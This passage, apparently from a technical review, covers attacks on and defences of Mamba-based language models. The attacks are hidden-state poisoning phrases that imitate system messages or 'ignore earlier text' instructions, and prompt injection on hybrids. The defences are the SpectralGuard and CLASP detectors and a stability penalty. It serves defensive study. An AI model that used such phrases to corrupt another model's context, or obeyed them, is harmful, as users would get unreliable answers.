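where B is the input weight before the step size is applied. The two factors of Δ cancel, so b approaches 0. With λ = B = 1, it is 0.095 for Δ = 0.1 and 0.001 for Δ = 0.001. Any explosion would have to come from rounding errors in a program that really performs the division.

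Qi and colleagues' measurements are better evidence of amplification than this argument. They compared the internal representations of original and attacked images before and after each component. After TRADES training, the relative difference between the two increased more than 40-fold across Mamba's state-space component, far more than in the other models. The term a'(x_s)h_(s-1) could cause such growth, but so could Mamba's input-dependent b and output map, and the experiment does not separate these causes. The linear layers that follow reduced the difference, which may be why Mamba's accuracy under attack stayed close to S4's.

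Attention also reduced these differences, so Qi and colleagues added a small trainable module that rescales the state-space output. With TRADES, the module raised DSS's accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.6% to 37.6%, about the same as Mega's. With projected gradient training, it raised accuracy under the training attack from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 28.5%. The improvement therefore depends on the training method, and testing only with the training attack would have missed the loss.

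### Short phrases that overwrite the state

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, studied erasure. Their attacker inserts a short phrase into a document so that the model forgets what came before it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take a set of elements whose transitions all have norm at most ρ, with ρ below 1. After L of these elements, the old state has shrunk to at most ρ^L times its original size.
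2. Let m be the largest contribution that any element in the set makes to the state, and end the phrase with that element.
3. The new contribution is larger than what remains of the old state if L > log(‖h‖/m) / log(1/ρ), where h is the state before the phrase.

If the old state is 1,000 times as large as m, four elements are enough when ρ = 0.1, but 66 are needed when ρ = 0.9. The argument applies to any text in a model whose multipliers all stay below a limit less than 1, so it does not prove that a short phrase can do special damage. That depends on whether the vocabulary contains elements that make the multipliers small in nearly all channels at once. Even if the new contribution is larger than the old state, it may not hide it if the two lie in different directions.

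To test this, Le Mercier and colleagues built six-element sequences for Mamba's first layer, choosing the best of 1,000 random candidates at each position. They compared the layer's state after a document followed by the sequence with its state after the sequence alone. In the best case, the two states had a cosine similarity of 0.997, so six elements can replace most of the first layer's state. But these optimised sequences mostly harmed the model's answers less than ordinary phrases did, so overwriting the first layer's state is not enough to erase the document from the whole model.

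### How much retrieval suffers

The main test used 120 abstracts of research papers, each with one true and one false statement to judge. The model read the abstract, then the inserted phrase, then six other abstracts, and finally the question. The seven phrases imitated system messages, completed answers or instructions to ignore earlier text. The table gives skill scores, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means every answer is correct:

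| Model | Type | No phrase | Average over seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, tuned to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, tuned to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba's skill fell by 62% on average, but its accuracy was only about 62% to begin with and fell to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. When Le Mercier and colleagues pooled four versions of the prompt, five of the seven phrases reduced accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The other two reduced it by less than two points, which was not statistically significant.

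Neither Transformer is a good comparison for Mamba. Pythia has the same size and training data, but its performance was already close to chance, so the phrases could hardly make it worse. SmolLM3 performed perfectly, but it had been tuned to follow instructions and Mamba had not. Jamba, which has 52 billion parameters and Mamba blocks in seven eighths of its layers, resisted the phrases as well as SmolLM3 did. This might be due to its attention layers, which can still look up the original abstract, or to its tuning and size.

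A further experiment helps to rule out the explanation that Mamba simply obeys the phrase. A phrase stating that the model had deleted the earlier text lowered Mamba's score by 7.5 points, and a matched phrase stating that the model had kept the text still lowered it by 5.4. The form of the phrase, which imitates a finished answer, therefore seems to matter more than its meaning. But the phrase may either erase earlier information from the state or only mislead the model about which part of the prompt to use. One could separate these explanations by saving the state before the phrase, restoring it afterwards and checking whether the answers recover.

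Le Mercier and colleagues also corrected a scoring error that had made one phrase appear to reduce accuracy to zero. Their program had cut the first letter off every answer, so it marked all 960 wrong. With correct scoring, accuracy was 59.7% after the phrase and 61.5% without it.

The correction also undermines their reported correlation of −0.97 between skill and the size of the output of Mamba's block 29 just after the phrase. The output sizes and corrected scores in their tables give a correlation of only about −0.2 without extra instructions in the prompt, and −0.1 with a reminder to use the right abstract. With the reminder, restoring the affected phrase's erroneous score of zero brings the correlation back to −0.97. A separate experiment still suggests that block 29 matters, because a sequence optimised to enlarge its output reduced skill to 0.117, lower than six of the seven phrases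 did.

### Hybrids and Mamba-2

Jamba's performance fell to zero under one optimised sequence, which contained an end-of-text token. The same sequence also made Pythia fail, though Pythia has no recurrent state to erase, so Le Mercier and colleagues call Jamba's failure mixed. Three instruction-tuned Transformers resisted the sequence.

They offer a second test as cleaner evidence that Jamba is vulnerable. It uses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document for the model to carry out. Adding a combination of distracting phrases before the instruction raised the success rate from 0.49 to 0.74 on Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama Transformer. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it lowered the rate from 0.27 to 0.17. However, a fake completed answer on its own multiplied the success rate by 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama, so the test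 does not show that the phrases work by erasing a recurrent state.

Mamba-2 uses one multiplier for all the state coordinates in a group, called a head, so a single small multiplier erases the head's whole state. However, an attacker has to find input elements that do this in many heads at once. The seven phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2, whose skill without a phrase was only 0.117. A search guided by another language model tried 95 more phrases, and 37 of them reduced Mamba-2's skill to zero. Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scored 0.892 without a phrase, at least 0.900 after six of the seven, and 0.683 after the other one.

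### Watching the transition matrices

In *SpectralGuard*, Bonetto (2026) proposed monitoring the transitions themselves, since erasing the state requires them to shrink it. SpectralGuard computes the spectral radius of the transition matrix at each element of the sequence. The simplest version raises an alarm when the radius falls below a threshold. The main version passes statistics from all 24 layers of a 130-million-parameter Mamba to a small trained classifier.

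For a diagonal matrix, the spectral radius is the largest multiplier, so it describes only the channel that decays most slowly. If one channel has a multiplier of 0.99 and all the others have 0.1, the radius is 0.99 although almost all the stored content is disappearing. Bonetto acknowledges that an attack on selected coordinates could escape detection. The guarantee that SpectralGuard detects every memory-erasing attack depends on the unproven assumption that such attacks always lower the radius below the threshold.

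The table gives the detection results, with false alarms as a share of harmless prompts. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Attacker | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Unaware of the detector | 0.619 | 67% |
| One layer | Keeps the radius near the threshold | 0.370 | 32% |
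| All layers | Unaware of the detector | 0.961 | 6% |
| All layers | Keeps the radius near the threshold | 0.950 | 6% |
| All layers | Imitates normal statistics in all layers | 0.842 | 10% |

The single-layer detector's F1 score was below the 0.667 it would have got by flagging every prompt, given that half of the 500 prompts in its main test were attacks. It failed because the average radius was almost the same for harmless prompts (0.9086) and attacks (0.9090).

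The multi-layer scores are high even against attackers who know about the detector, but the test may not measure whether the detector recognises erasure. The harmless prompts were Wikipedia text and the attacks were text with shuffled words, so the classifier may have learned to recognise scrambled language. The results for the adaptive attacks also don't include how much memory those attacks destroyed, and an attack that keeps every statistic normal may do little harm.

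A separate gradient attack reduced the average radius from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy on a recall task from 72.3% to 19.8%. Bonetto also reports that, before the attack, the model solved 61% of grade-school mathematics problems and 48% of programming tasks. A 130-million-parameter language model without further training normally scores far lower, which casts doubt on the whole experiment.

To show that a low radius causes forgetting, Bonetto scaled down the transitions whenever their radius exceeded a limit. Even with a limit of 0.99, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the limit applied to all layers and to 2% when it applied to one. Yet in the same paper's recall tests, accuracy was above 80% whenever the radius was at least 0.95 without intervention, so the scaling may have damaged the network in some other way.

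With a threshold chosen for Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, SpectralGuard had an F1 score of 0.891 on 250 prompts. The average radius of harmless prompts was 0.294, below SpectralGuard's default threshold of 0.30, so each model needs its own threshold. Monitoring all layers of the small Mamba made generation about 15% slower.

### Detecting the phrases in documents

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, instead trained a classifier to recognise attack phrases from the outputs of Mamba's blocks. The classifier screens a document before it goes to another language model. It labels each element as harmful or harmless, and flags the document if it labels even one element harmful. The test used 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unchanged, with one or two attack phrases, and with harmless phrases in the same places.

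CLASP reached an F1 score of 99.3% for whole documents and 95.9% for individual elements on 15 attack phrases that also appeared in training. The document score fell to 96.9% when training left out one phrase at a time. When training left out a whole group of structurally similar phrases, the document score fell to 91.6% on average and 82.2% for the hardest group.

These scores depend on how common attacks are. In the test, one document in three contained an attack, and the precision and recall imply that CLASP flagged about 0.4% of the clean documents. If one résumé in 1,000 contained an attack, roughly four out of five flagged résumés would be clean. For the hardest group of phrases, CLASP missed 17% of attacks and flagged about 9% of clean documents.

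Le Mercier and colleagues classify each element using only the block outputs at its own position, to keep the classifier from memorising the phrases. But those outputs depend on earlier elements through Mamba's state, so the classifier may still recognise familiar wording. The researchers tested the detector only on résumés and only against attackers who did not know about it. The harmless-sounding phrase that lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points suggests that an attacker could evade the detector with a phrase that disrupts retrieval without mentioning deletion.

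### Penalising unstable transitions

A third defence changes the model during training. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, proved a stability theorem for selective models in continuous time. It assumes that a single measure of the state's energy decays at a guaranteed rate under every transition the input can select. The size of the state is then bounded by the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting state and decays over time, and one that depends on the largest input.

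For training, they derived a related condition on each step of Mamba. The energy ½hᵀPh, where P is a chosen matrix, may rise by at most the energy the input supplies (the inner product of input and output) minus an energy loss proportional to the squared length of the state. They express this condition as a matrix that must have no positive eigenvalues, and add its largest positive eigenvalue to the training loss.

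In a forecasting model that uses Mamba for long-range patterns, the penalty reduced violations of the condition by about 92% across seven datasets and four forecasting horizons. The error on clean data stayed within 0.018% of its original value. When the inputs were corrupted with noise, spikes, missing blocks and other changes, the penalty improved the measurements of Mamba's internal state, including its size, but did not make the forecasts more accurate.

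This result is less surprising given that a limit on the size of the state only loosely restricts how far a corrupted input can move the forecast. That movement depends on the difference between the states that the clean and corrupted inputs produce, and two states of length at most R can still be 2R apart. The theorem also treats the signal that selects the transition and the signal that drives the state as separate, whereas in Mamba an attacker changes both at once. Zubić and Scaramuzza acknowledge that the condition covers only Mamba's core, not the layers around it.

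The penalty also cannot prevent erasure, because a transition that wipes out the state loses energy and so easily satisfies the condition. Preventing erasure requires a lower limit on the multipliers. If no element could push a channel's multiplier below 0.9, six elements would leave at least 53% of its content instead of a millionth. Wang and colleagues' polarized networks contain the extreme case, a channel with its multiplier fixed at 1, whose content no input can shrink. But channels with a lower limit also keep irrelevant or malicious content for longer, and the reason to make transitions depend on the input is to let the network discard such content.
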